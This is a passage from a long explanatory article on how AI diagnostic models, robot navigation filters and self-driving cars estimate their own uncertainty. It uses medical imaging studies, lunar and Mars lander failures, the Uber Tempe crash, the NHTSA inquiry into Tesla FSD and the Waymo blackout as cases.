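| "No" answers that are right | 100% | about 44% |
| Difference in mean confidence | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Answer part | −0.016 | about +0.006 |

In healthy volunteers, "no" is always the correct answer. Correctness therefore doesn't vary within either answer, so the within-answer part is zero and the models' higher confidence in "yes" can only look harmful. In patients, a "yes" is right more often than a "no", so the same difference in confidence looks useful. The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups for all eight models.

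The 97% and 90.5% are averages over both groups, so the figures in the last row are approximate. Pooling the groups may also hide a real difference in confidence between right and wrong answers among patients. All of Gemma-4-12B's correct "yes" answers came from patients, but more than 90% of its false ones came from volunteers, so their equal average confidence is weak evidence about patients alone. The gate results suggest that there is some difference, because a high threshold lowered the error rate of the model's "yes" answers on patients' slices from about 17% to 10% or less.

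How often a model's "yes" is right also depends on the share of slices that show a lesion. That share was 70% in the patient data, but if it were 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 81% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers would be wrong. A confidence threshold set in a tumour clinic could therefore fail badly for people with headaches, few of whom have a tumour.

Testing the gate only on healthy people would be even worse, because a model can pass by rarely answering "yes". InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% error target on volunteers without deferring any slices, but it missed 58% of the patients' lesions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% target on volunteers, also without deferring any slices, but missed 96% of the lesions.

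A confidence threshold should at least outperform a rule that considers only the answer. At an allowed error rate of 20%, accepting every "yes" from Gemma-4-12B keeps 51.9% of the patients' slices, more than the best confidence threshold keeps. For MedGemma-4B, accepting every "yes" keeps 35.2%, while a confidence threshold keeps none. MedGemma-4B seems to state higher confidence for "no", its less reliable answer on patients, so a threshold accepts the wrong answers first.

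### Why recalibration does not help

Recalibrating the confidence scores without changing how they rank the answers would not have fixed these gates, because every threshold would still accept a set of answers that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues had already tried.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit on questions about radiology images. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the stated confidence to the observed accuracy, cut the average calibration error of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from 41.9 to 4.2 points on open-ended questions. It did not change the AUROC, which measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

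Fitting separate corrections for "yes" and "no" answers could change how they rank. MedGemma-4B's "yes" answers on patients would then get a corrected confidence of about 84% and its "no" answers 38%, so a gate could accept the "yes" answers. But that gate would only repeat the rule that ignores stated confidence, and both percentages would be wrong in a population with fewer tumours.

Byun and colleagues improved how well a model's stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. They altered the image, checked how the model's outputs changed, and used this to score whether the answer depended on the image. Adding this score raised the AUROC of stated confidence by an average of 10 points on open-ended questions.

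### Better ways to get a confidence score

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) compares MedGemma-27B with Gemma-3-27B, the general model it was built from, on sorting images of bowel tissue into nine types. MedGemma stated the same confidence for 96% of the images, and its AUROC for detecting errors was about 0.5, no better than chance, compared with 0.70 for Gemma-3. When the researchers rewrote the instructions as step-by-step rules, MedGemma's confidence became about as useful as Gemma-3's for choosing which images to defer. A hospital that changes its prompt should therefore retest its rule for deferring images.

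Training can also improve the confidence a model states. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes fine-tuning two small models for this purpose, using versions of each question with the image removed or the text altered. Calibration error fell by at least 60%, and the models' stated confidence became at least 26% better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with no loss of accuracy.

Another option is to ignore the stated number and read the token probabilities. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight uncertainty estimates for 12 models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. The probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best at detecting errors for 11 of the 12 models. Its AUROC was 0.72 for the most accurate model but only 0.55 for MedGemma-27B. When the researchers replaced the correct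 option with "None of the options is correct", accuracy fell sharply but uncertainty barely rose. This is worrying for clinical use, where the patient's disease may not be on the doctor's list of possible diagnoses.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, asked how many answers a hospital could accept without review. They compared nine confidence scores for five open-weight models. Some scores came from asking the model to rate or check its own answer, some from token probabilities, and some from trained probes, which are small networks that predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

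For each score, the researchers used labelled questions to look for a threshold that would, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate among answered questions below a target on new questions of the same kind. This is stricter than picking the best threshold afterwards. On SLAKE, a set of questions about X-ray, CT and MRI images, each of the three most accurate models had a score that allowed it to answer 48% to 55% of questions with at most 20% errors. Retraining a probe on about 500 local questions, and using another 500 to set the threshold, raised the share to 70% for one model. With at most 10% errors, the highest share of questions answered was 27%.

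At 5%, no score for any model passed on any of the three datasets. The models made too many errors even among their most confident answers. A lack of labels does not fully explain the result, because under the method's formula fewer than 200 accepted answers would have been enough if none were wrong, and SLAKE alone supplied about 1,000 labelled questions.

Asking the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 worked badly. With a single threshold for all five models, which is a harder test, no answers on any dataset could be accepted at a 20% error rate using these ratings, while token probabilities allowed 11.5% of answers to be accepted on SLAKE.

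Two other findings are reasons for caution about the probes. A classifier that saw only the text of the question predicted errors better than any probe without local training, so much of what a confidence score captures may be how easy that kind of question is. The researchers also replaced medical images with unrelated photographs. Where the answer stayed the same, no trained probe had given it lower confidence, although a doctor would want a warning when an answer ignores the scan.

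### Do stronger models state better confidence?

The best results for stated confidence come from larger commercial models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o on 94 multiple-choice cases. Gemini answered about 74% correctly, compared with a median of 59% for the radiologists and trainees who had taken the same quizzes online.

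The confidence stated in a single reply detected errors moderately well for GPT-5 (AUROC 0.72) and Claude (0.71), but hardly at all for Gemini (0.53). The researchers then asked each question 20 times and scored each answer by multiplying the share of replies that chose it by their average stated confidence. If 12 of 20 replies choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. Using the top answer's score raised the AUROC to 0.83 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT-5, but lowered it slightly to 0.68 for Claude.

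For Gemini, most of the gain came from repeating the question, since the share of replies that agreed had an AUROC of 0.79 by itself. A doctor could roughly replicate this by asking the same question several times in separate chats. The study had only 94 cases, so each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, and the study did not test a gate with an error limit.

Other tests of commercial models are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) found that three cheaper models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were overconfident on 78 cases, and that their ratings were at most weakly related to case difficulty. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) measured a calibration error of 41 points for GPT-5.1 on chest X-rays. Many of the replies in that test were long reports with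 one confidence figure for the whole text, and a single invented or missing finding counted as an error. A separate figure for each finding would be more useful to a doctor.

Some chat-style models may be underconfident. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark of Oral Autoimmune Blistering Diseases* reports a calibration error of 25 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8 for Gemini Pro 3. But Claude's Brier score, the average squared gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was 0.10. A score that low would be unlikely if Claude's confidence were 25 points too high, so Claude was probably underconfident. A gate that defers low-confidence cases would then defer too many, which is safer than accepting too many.

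RadLE 2.0, a benchmark from Ashoka University in India, covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model but did not score highest. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

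A high score on this benchmark would not show that a model is ready to decide alone. When gains and losses are equal, a confident answer has a positive expected gain whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The earlier mammogram example required the chance of a miss to be below 0.2%, and none of these studies comes close to showing that stated confidence can meet that limit. Until one does, a doctor can take low stated confidence as a reason to look again, but should not skip the scan because the model states high confidence.

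## How does a robot track its own position error, and what happens when it trusts itself too much?

A robot continuously calculates its position, speed and orientation from imperfect sensors, a process called state estimation. It gives less weight to sources it expects to have larger errors, so a wrong uncertainty estimate leads to a wrong position. The scan classifiers in the earlier sections, by contrast, give the same diagnosis however badly calibrated their confidence is.

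Most robots track their position error with a Kalman filter, a method from 1960, or a close relative. The filter stores its best estimate of each quantity, such as position or speed, together with a covariance matrix. The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each quantity, which is the square of its standard deviation. The other entries describe how the errors in different quantities are correlated. If a robot's speed estimate is too high, its position estimate will soon be too far ahead, so a reading that corrects one can also correct the other.

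### Predict, compare, update

For a single quantity such as altitude, the filter repeats three steps:

1. It moves the last estimate forward using the known speed and acceleration, and adds some variance for unknown disturbances. This gives a predicted altitude with variance *P*.
2. It subtracts the predicted altitude from the measured one. Engineers call this difference the innovation. If the sensor noise has variance *R*, the innovation should have variance *P* + *R*.
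3. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

new altitude = predicted altitude + *K* × innovation

new variance = (1 − *K*) × *P*.

Suppose the predicted altitude is 2,000 m with a standard deviation of 30 m, and an altimeter with a standard deviation of 10 m reads 2,040 m. Then *K* is 900/1,000 = 0.9, the new altitude is 2,036 m, and the new standard deviation is about 9.5 m.

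The reading does not appear in the formula for the new variance. If the altimeter had read 5,000 m and the filter had used that reading, the filter's stated error would have shrunk by the same amount. The covariance gives the expected size of the errors if the filter's assumptions are correct, and a basic Kalman filter never checks it against the actual errors.

Because sensors sometimes fail, most systems put a gate in front of the update. Unlike a deferral gate, it screens the readings that go into the estimate. The filter rejects a reading if

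innovation² / (*P* + *R*) > limit.

With correct assumptions, this test value exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a limit of 3.84 gives a 95% gate.

Suppose that a lander's predicted altitude is 2,000 m and its altimeter correctly reads 5,000 m. If the filter's stated standard deviation is 30 m, the test value is 3,000² / (30² + 10²) = 9,000, and the filter discards the reading. If the stated standard deviation is 1,600 m, the test value is about 3.5, so the filter accepts the reading and moves its estimate almost all the way to 5,000 m. The filter would start accepting the reading at a stated standard deviation of about 1,530 m. A filter that starts at 30 m and adds 100 m² of variance per second would take six and a half hours to reach that value.

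It also matters where the engineer puts the extra uncertainty. If the engineer adds the 1,600 m to the altimeter's noise instead, the test value is again about 3.5 and the reading passes. But *K* is then close to zero, so the estimate rises by only about a metre.

### A correct reading rejected above the Moon

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R, in April 2023 after its software rejected correct altitude readings. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander flew over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. The newsletter Moon Monday identifies the crater as Atlas and the sensor as a laser rangefinder. The software was designed to reject altitude readings far from the lander's own estimate, in case the sensor broke, so it treated the jump as a sensor fault and rejected the altitude data from then on.

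The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, and its estimated altitude reached zero, but its true altitude was about 5 km. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell to the surface.

ispace's report describes the rejection rule only as a response to a "large gap" between the reading and the estimate. It gives no covariance and does not state whether the limit depended on one. The record therefore shows that the software favoured its own estimate over a working sensor, but not how small an error it assumed. A fixed limit of 1 km, for example, would have rejected the readings whatever the covariance was. The cliff also accounts for only 3 km of the 5 km error. The estimate may have drifted further without altimeter readings, but the report does not explain the difference.

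The company had changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021. Its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route, so they did not reveal the problem.

*Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), recommends ways to recover from this kind of failure. If a filter rejects readings because its covariance has become too small, but its estimate is still reasonable, the operator can enlarge the covariance and keep the estimate. In the lander example, resetting the standard deviation from 30 m to 1,600 m would make the filter accept the next reading. The handbook also recommends a command that forces the filter to use a given type of measurement even when the gate would reject it.

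A lander in its final minutes needs software that can decide when to do this. A run of rejections could be one trigger. With a correct filter and a 95% gate, five rejections in a row should occur by chance only about once in three million tries. But a broken altimeter would produce the same run, so the software also needs other evidence, such as a second altimeter or a terrain map that shows the cliff.

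### Too little to measure on Mars

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had the opposite problem, because its camera supplied too few measurements. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes the helicopter's navigation algorithm as a 21-state extended Kalman filter that used an altimeter as well as the camera. The camera pointed down and tracked pebbles and other ground features to estimate how fast the helicopter was moving. Engineers had designed the system for flat, pebbly terrain and up to five flights. By its 72nd flight, on January 18, 2024, Ingenuity was among steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

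NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes the most likely course of the Ingenuity helicopter's crash. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could not find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, Ingenuity was on the ground and had lost contact. Photographs indicate that it landed at high horizontal speed. The impact on a slope probably tipped it so quickly that all four rotor blades snapped. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, told SpaceNews and others at a briefing that steep local slopes may also have contributed to the navigation error.

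Without the camera, a filter must calculate speed by adding up accelerations, and small errors accumulate. If its estimate of which way is down is wrong by one degree, it counts a little of Mars's gravity as sideways acceleration. After 12 seconds, the speed estimate is off by about 0.8 m/s. A good filter would increase its stated speed error over those seconds.

NASA's account does not say whether Ingenuity's filter did so. It shows that the system lacked data, but not that it was overconfident. Even an accurate warning might have come too late, since the helicopter was already descending. The flight software could have used a warning only if it had an alternative, such as climbing again and flying back to rougher ground. A warning would have been more useful before take-off, and an earlier landing had provided one. NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* reports that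 smooth terrain had already caused a rough landing on December 22, 2023. Some road vehicles have a related problem when their software fails to detect poor visibility.

### Testing whether the stated error is realistic

Engineers test a covariance much as researchers test calibration, by comparing stated errors with actual ones. They use two measures, which for a single quantity are

normalised innovation squared = innovation² / (*P* + *R*)

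normalised estimation error squared = (estimate − true value)² / *P*.

Each measure should average 1 for a single quantity. For several quantities, the formulas use the full covariance matrix, and the average should equal the number of quantities. The first measure is the number that the gate tests. A robot can compute it while working because it does not require the true position. The second measure tests the stated position error directly, but it requires the true position, which usually comes from a simulation or an accurate external tracking system.

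*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Engineers simulate many runs, average each measure across them, and compare the averages with upper and lower limits. An average above the upper limit means the filter is overconfident, and one below the lower limit means it is underconfident.

*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a simulated system for tracking drones by radio whose filter was overconfident. The normalised estimation error squared, which compares the actual error with the filter's estimated uncertainty, averaged 23.29 instead of the expected 4, so the actual errors were about 2.4 times as large as the filter estimated. Changing the assumed measurement noise could not make the filter pass both tests.

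As with conformal coverage, a filter's uncertainty estimates can be right on average even if it is overconfident over sand and underconfident over pebbles, so engineers should test each condition separately.

Gating can distort the first measure because it removes the largest innovations before the average is computed (Or, 2025, *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*). For a two-dimensional measurement and a 95% gate, the average among accepted readings should be 1.685, not 2. An engineer who expects 2 will think the filter overestimates its uncertainty and reduce the assumed noise. That makes the gate stricter, so the filter rejects more valid readings.

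In 1,200 simulated runs, Or tested this on a tracking filter whose assumptions were otherwise correct. Automatic tuning towards the wrong target reduced the assumed noise variance to about 80% of its true value, and the filter accepted 91.0% of readings. With the corrected target, the assumed variance stayed within about 4% of the true value and the filter accepted 93.9%. Even then, the normalised estimation error squared averaged 4.4 instead of the expected 4. A filter can therefore pass the test on innovations and still understate its position error.

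If a filter rejects every altimeter reading, there are no accepted altitude innovations (differences between measured and predicted altitude) to test. Engineers should also monitor the share of readings the filter rejects.

### Why filters become overconfident

Filters often become overconfident because they treat related errors as independent. Suppose a filter averages 100 position readings, each with a standard deviation of 10 m. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1 m. But if an error shared by all the readings has a standard deviation of 8 m and the independent errors have a standard deviation of 6 m, the average has a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²/100), or about 8 m, while the filter still calculates 1 m.

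This can easily happen when one filter feeds another. Many satellite-navigation receivers and other sensors smooth their data internally before passing on a position. Each position then depends partly on earlier readings, so its error resembles the previous position's error. In a chapter of the NASA handbook, James McCabe warns that this greatly increases the risk to the whole navigation system, even when the noise figure on the sensor's data sheet is correct. Engineers can make the filter estimate the shared error too, but they then have to assume how large it is and how quickly it changes.

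Another cause is linearisation. The basic Kalman filter assumes that measurements depend linearly on the robot's state. An extended Kalman filter handles curved relationships by replacing each curve with its tangent at the current estimate. This works well if the estimate is close to the truth.

A spacecraft might measure its distance from a beacon 100 km away to within 1 m. If its sideways position is wrong by 1 km, the true distance is about 5 m longer than the straight-line approximation gives. The filter does not account for this difference and reports an error of about 1 m along the line to the beacon, although the actual error may be 5 m. Carpenter and D'Souza describe how Space Shuttle engineers dealt with this problem by adding an extra term to *P* + *R* in the formula for *K*, so that very precise measurements reduced the covariance more slowly. The Artemis I mission also used this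 technique, known as underweighting.

Linearisation can also add false information. A robot that maps an unknown building from the inside cannot tell which way is north, because rotating the whole map would leave every measurement unchanged. But the filter makes each straight-line approximation around a slightly different estimate, and the small inconsistencies between these approximations can look like information about direction. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) describes this as a typical reason why mapping filters understate their errors.

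Delays can have a similar effect on the gate. If a drone flies at 20 m/s and its software treats a position reading from 0.2 seconds ago as current, an accurate reading appears 4 m off. With a combined standard deviation of 1 m, the test value is 16 and the filter rejects the reading. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that cameras are particularly prone to such delays because image processing takes time.

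### Learning how noisy each measurement is

Many navigation systems use the same value of *R* under all conditions. VINS-Mono, a widely used system for cameras and motion sensors, assumes an error of 1.5 pixels for every visual feature, in bright light or in near darkness. Recent systems instead train a neural network to predict the noise of each measurement. During training, the network minimises the average of

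error² / (2 × variance) + ½ log(variance).

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the second penalises one that is needlessly large. If the error is 3 m, the penalty is 4.5 for a predicted standard deviation of 1 m, 1.6 for 3 m, and 2.3 for 10 m.

Fei, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-I²*, applied this approach to both a camera and motion sensors. They tested the start-up phase, in which a robot must estimate its speed and the direction of gravity from 2.5 seconds of data. Their system succeeded on 99.9% of segments from one set of drone recordings, while earlier methods reached at most 87%. On a harder set with large and busy scenes, it succeeded on 80%, compared with 56% for the best earlier method and 8% for VINS-Mono.

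The learned uncertainty explains only part of this. When the researchers gave all measurements equal, fixed weights in the same system, the average error in the estimated direction of gravity on the drone recordings rose only from 0.42 to 0.46 degrees. Earlier methods had errors of at least 0.9 degrees, so most of the improvement over them came from other parts of the system. The learned weights mattered more for orientation, where they cut the error from 0.36 to 0.22 degrees.

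Using learned uncertainty only for the motion sensors raised the speed error from 0.021 to 0.053 m/s. The filter depends on the ratio between the two variances, so a realistic variance for one sensor can increase the error if the other's is on a different scale.

The network for the motion sensors also tended to be overconfident on new recordings. Fei and colleagues corrected this by setting aside some of the training recordings and using them only to adjust the uncertainty predictions. Temperature scaling uses held-out cases for the same reason.

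A fixed noise value tuned on training data is a stronger baseline than equal weights. In *UNRIO*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this baseline to test a radar system that estimates a robot's speed. Predicting a separate variance for each radar frame gave a more accurate path than the tuned constant on 18 of 23 recordings. On a second dataset, it was more accurate on seven of ten, which could easily be due to chance.

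The researchers' network already predicted the distance to objects and the uncertainty of each distance, so in another version of the system they used the distance uncertainty to judge how reliable the speed measurements were. On the second dataset, this version did worse than the tuned constant on nine of ten recordings. When a person walks past the robot, the radar may measure their distance very precisely, but their movement still distorts the robot's estimate of its own speed, so low uncertainty about one quantity is no reason to trust another.

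For lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) reports that predicting a covariance for each scan generally matched or improved on using a fixed one. However, the network was trained on the first 70% of each drive and tested on the rest, so the results don't show how well it would work in a new city or with a different sensor.

These methods mainly improve *R*, the assumed noise of the measurements. That could help a helicopter over featureless sand, if the network has learned that such images give poor speed estimates. It would not help the lander in the earlier example, because its assumed altimeter noise of 10 m was already correct. The mistake was in *P*, so the gate would still reject the reading.

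## What happens when a self-driving car is unsure, or does not notice that it cannot see?

A self-driving car has to estimate what other road users are doing as well as its own position. Its software detects objects with cameras, radar or lidar, labels each one as a vehicle, a cyclist or something else, predicts where the object will go, and plans the car's path. The software can fail to pass uncertainty about a label on to the planning step. A blinded camera may miss an object, and the software then has no detection to which it could assign an uncertainty. Even when the software detects high uncertainty, the car may have to wait for help.

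### A label that kept changing

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

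| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between moving along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
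| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted a path from the object's past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after it had labelled the person as a pedestrian for some time. It never gave the woman that label, because Uber's design did not allow for jaywalkers.

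The object's movement was much less uncertain than its label. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 4 m in three seconds, roughly the width of a lane on that road. A tracker that stored position and speed separately from the label, as a Kalman filter can, would probably have shown that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

The software could also have made a prediction for every plausible label and weighted the results by probability. Suppose an object has a 50% chance of being a vehicle, 30% of being a bicycle and 20% of being something else, and that the chances of it entering the car's lane are 0.05%, 0.5% and 10% respectively. The weighted chance is about 2.2%, while the most likely label alone gives 0.05%. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the car should slow down when the chance is above 0.1%. It would therefore slow down if it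 used the weighted chance, but not if it used only the most likely label. The NTSB's timeline gives labels without probabilities, so it doesn't show how sure the software was of each one. But the label kept changing, which was a sign of doubt that the software could have used.

The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding a collision required harder braking than its design allowed. It then held back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had not designed it to do so if braking could only make the crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before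 the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Acting earlier would have required much less certainty. Based on the NTSB's speeds and distances, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact when the software first applied the label "bicycle". Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car could have stopped in about 42 m within Uber's own limits. Gentle braking of 2 m/s² from 3.8 seconds before impact, when the label began to switch back and forth, would have brought the car to the same point 0.9 seconds later and at about 24 mph. Gentle braking does little harm if the alarm is false, so it is a better response to an early, doubtful warning than waiting until only an emergency stop could prevent a collision.

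Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

The operator was the main safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber, which had removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked how the remaining one behaved. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when that would only make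 a crash less severe. It also brought back the second operator and left Volvo's braking system on.

### When a blinded camera reports an empty road

The Uber software at least detected an object. If glare or fog hides a stopped car from a camera, the software may report an empty road. Suppose 1% of stretches of road contain a stopped car, and the software detects 99.9% of these cars in clear weather but only 60% in glare. Among stretches reported as empty, about 1 in 100,000 would contain a stopped car in clear weather, compared with about 1 in 250 in glare. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour in a similar way. Because the software gives the same output in both conditions, even though it is about 400 times as likely to be wrong in glare, the car needs a separate estimate of how well it can see.

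The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's cars make that estimate well enough. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. In 2021, when Tesla began phasing out radar, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view is degraded. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

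NHTSA has not found that the cars are defective, and its letters to Tesla refer to an "alleged defect". It has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA writes, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each one the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency says the data "raise concerns" about the original detection system and a later update.

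The nine crashes alone don't give a failure rate, which would also require the number of miles driven in glare, fog or dust, and the number of times the system warned the driver correctly. The agency believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

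Tesla began developing the update on June 28, 2024, a day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla says the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of Tesla's owner's manual, warns that low light, direct sun, fog and other poor conditions can significantly degrade performance. In April 2025, the company said that a new way of processing camera signals, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

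The argument about supervision has some merit, since a driver can usually see fog. But a driver can't see which objects the software has failed to detect, and a general warning in a manual doesn't help much when the driver needs to intervene. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene. NHTSA also asks about public statements that seem to conflict with the manual, including a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

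In its letter, the agency asks Tesla what confidence threshold triggers each alert, and why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, but a silent alert only works if the driver looks at the screen. The agency also asks how often the detection system raises false alarms and misses real problems, and whether changes to reduce needless braking made it miss more real problems.

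Tesla mainly uses a camera inside the car to check that the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. A low sun could therefore blind the road cameras and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses that disable the monitoring.

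### How far can the car see?

A warning that visibility is poor is less useful than an estimate of the distance at which the car could detect a stopped vehicle. The car can compare this with the distance it needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking).

At 30 m/s (67 mph), a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² travels 75 m before braking and another 75 m while braking, or 150 m in total. If fog reduces the detection distance to 80 m, that driver can stop in time only at about 19 m/s (43 mph) or less. The car should therefore slow down or warn the driver before any obstacle appears. If it is still travelling at 30 m/s when it detects a stopped vehicle 80 m ahead, the driver has 2.7 seconds before impact and needs 2.5 of them to react. The agency has asked Tesla for FSD's maximum detection distances in clear conditions, fog,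 smoke and glare, which would allow this kind of comparison.

A car can estimate its detection distance from the contrast in its images, or from how far away it can still recognise lane markings. A second type of sensor, such as radar, provides another check. Radar works in glare and is much less affected by fog than a camera, so a vehicle that appears on radar but not in the images is evidence that the cameras are missing things. The agency has asked Tesla for material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", though the title alone is not evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded. Adding sensors is no guarantee either, since Uber's test car had cameras, radar and lidar, but its software discarded much of what they measured.

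Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes, alert thresholds and changes to reduce needless braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October 2026, Digital Trends still listed the investigation as an engineering analysis, and its timeline showed no resulting recall.

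### A thousand cars with the same question

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so a car that is unsure can ask a remote worker. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and that the resulting delays added to congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

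City officials gave a more serious account at a hearing in March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. (Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city, so the higher figure may count some cars more than once.) People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. Waymo apologised for the disruption.

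At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, but a simple calculation shows how quickly the work can grow:

operators busy = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per answer / 60.

If 1,000 cars each request help from an operator once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer, about eight operators are busy on average. If a power cut makes each car request help every six minutes, the average rises to about 167.

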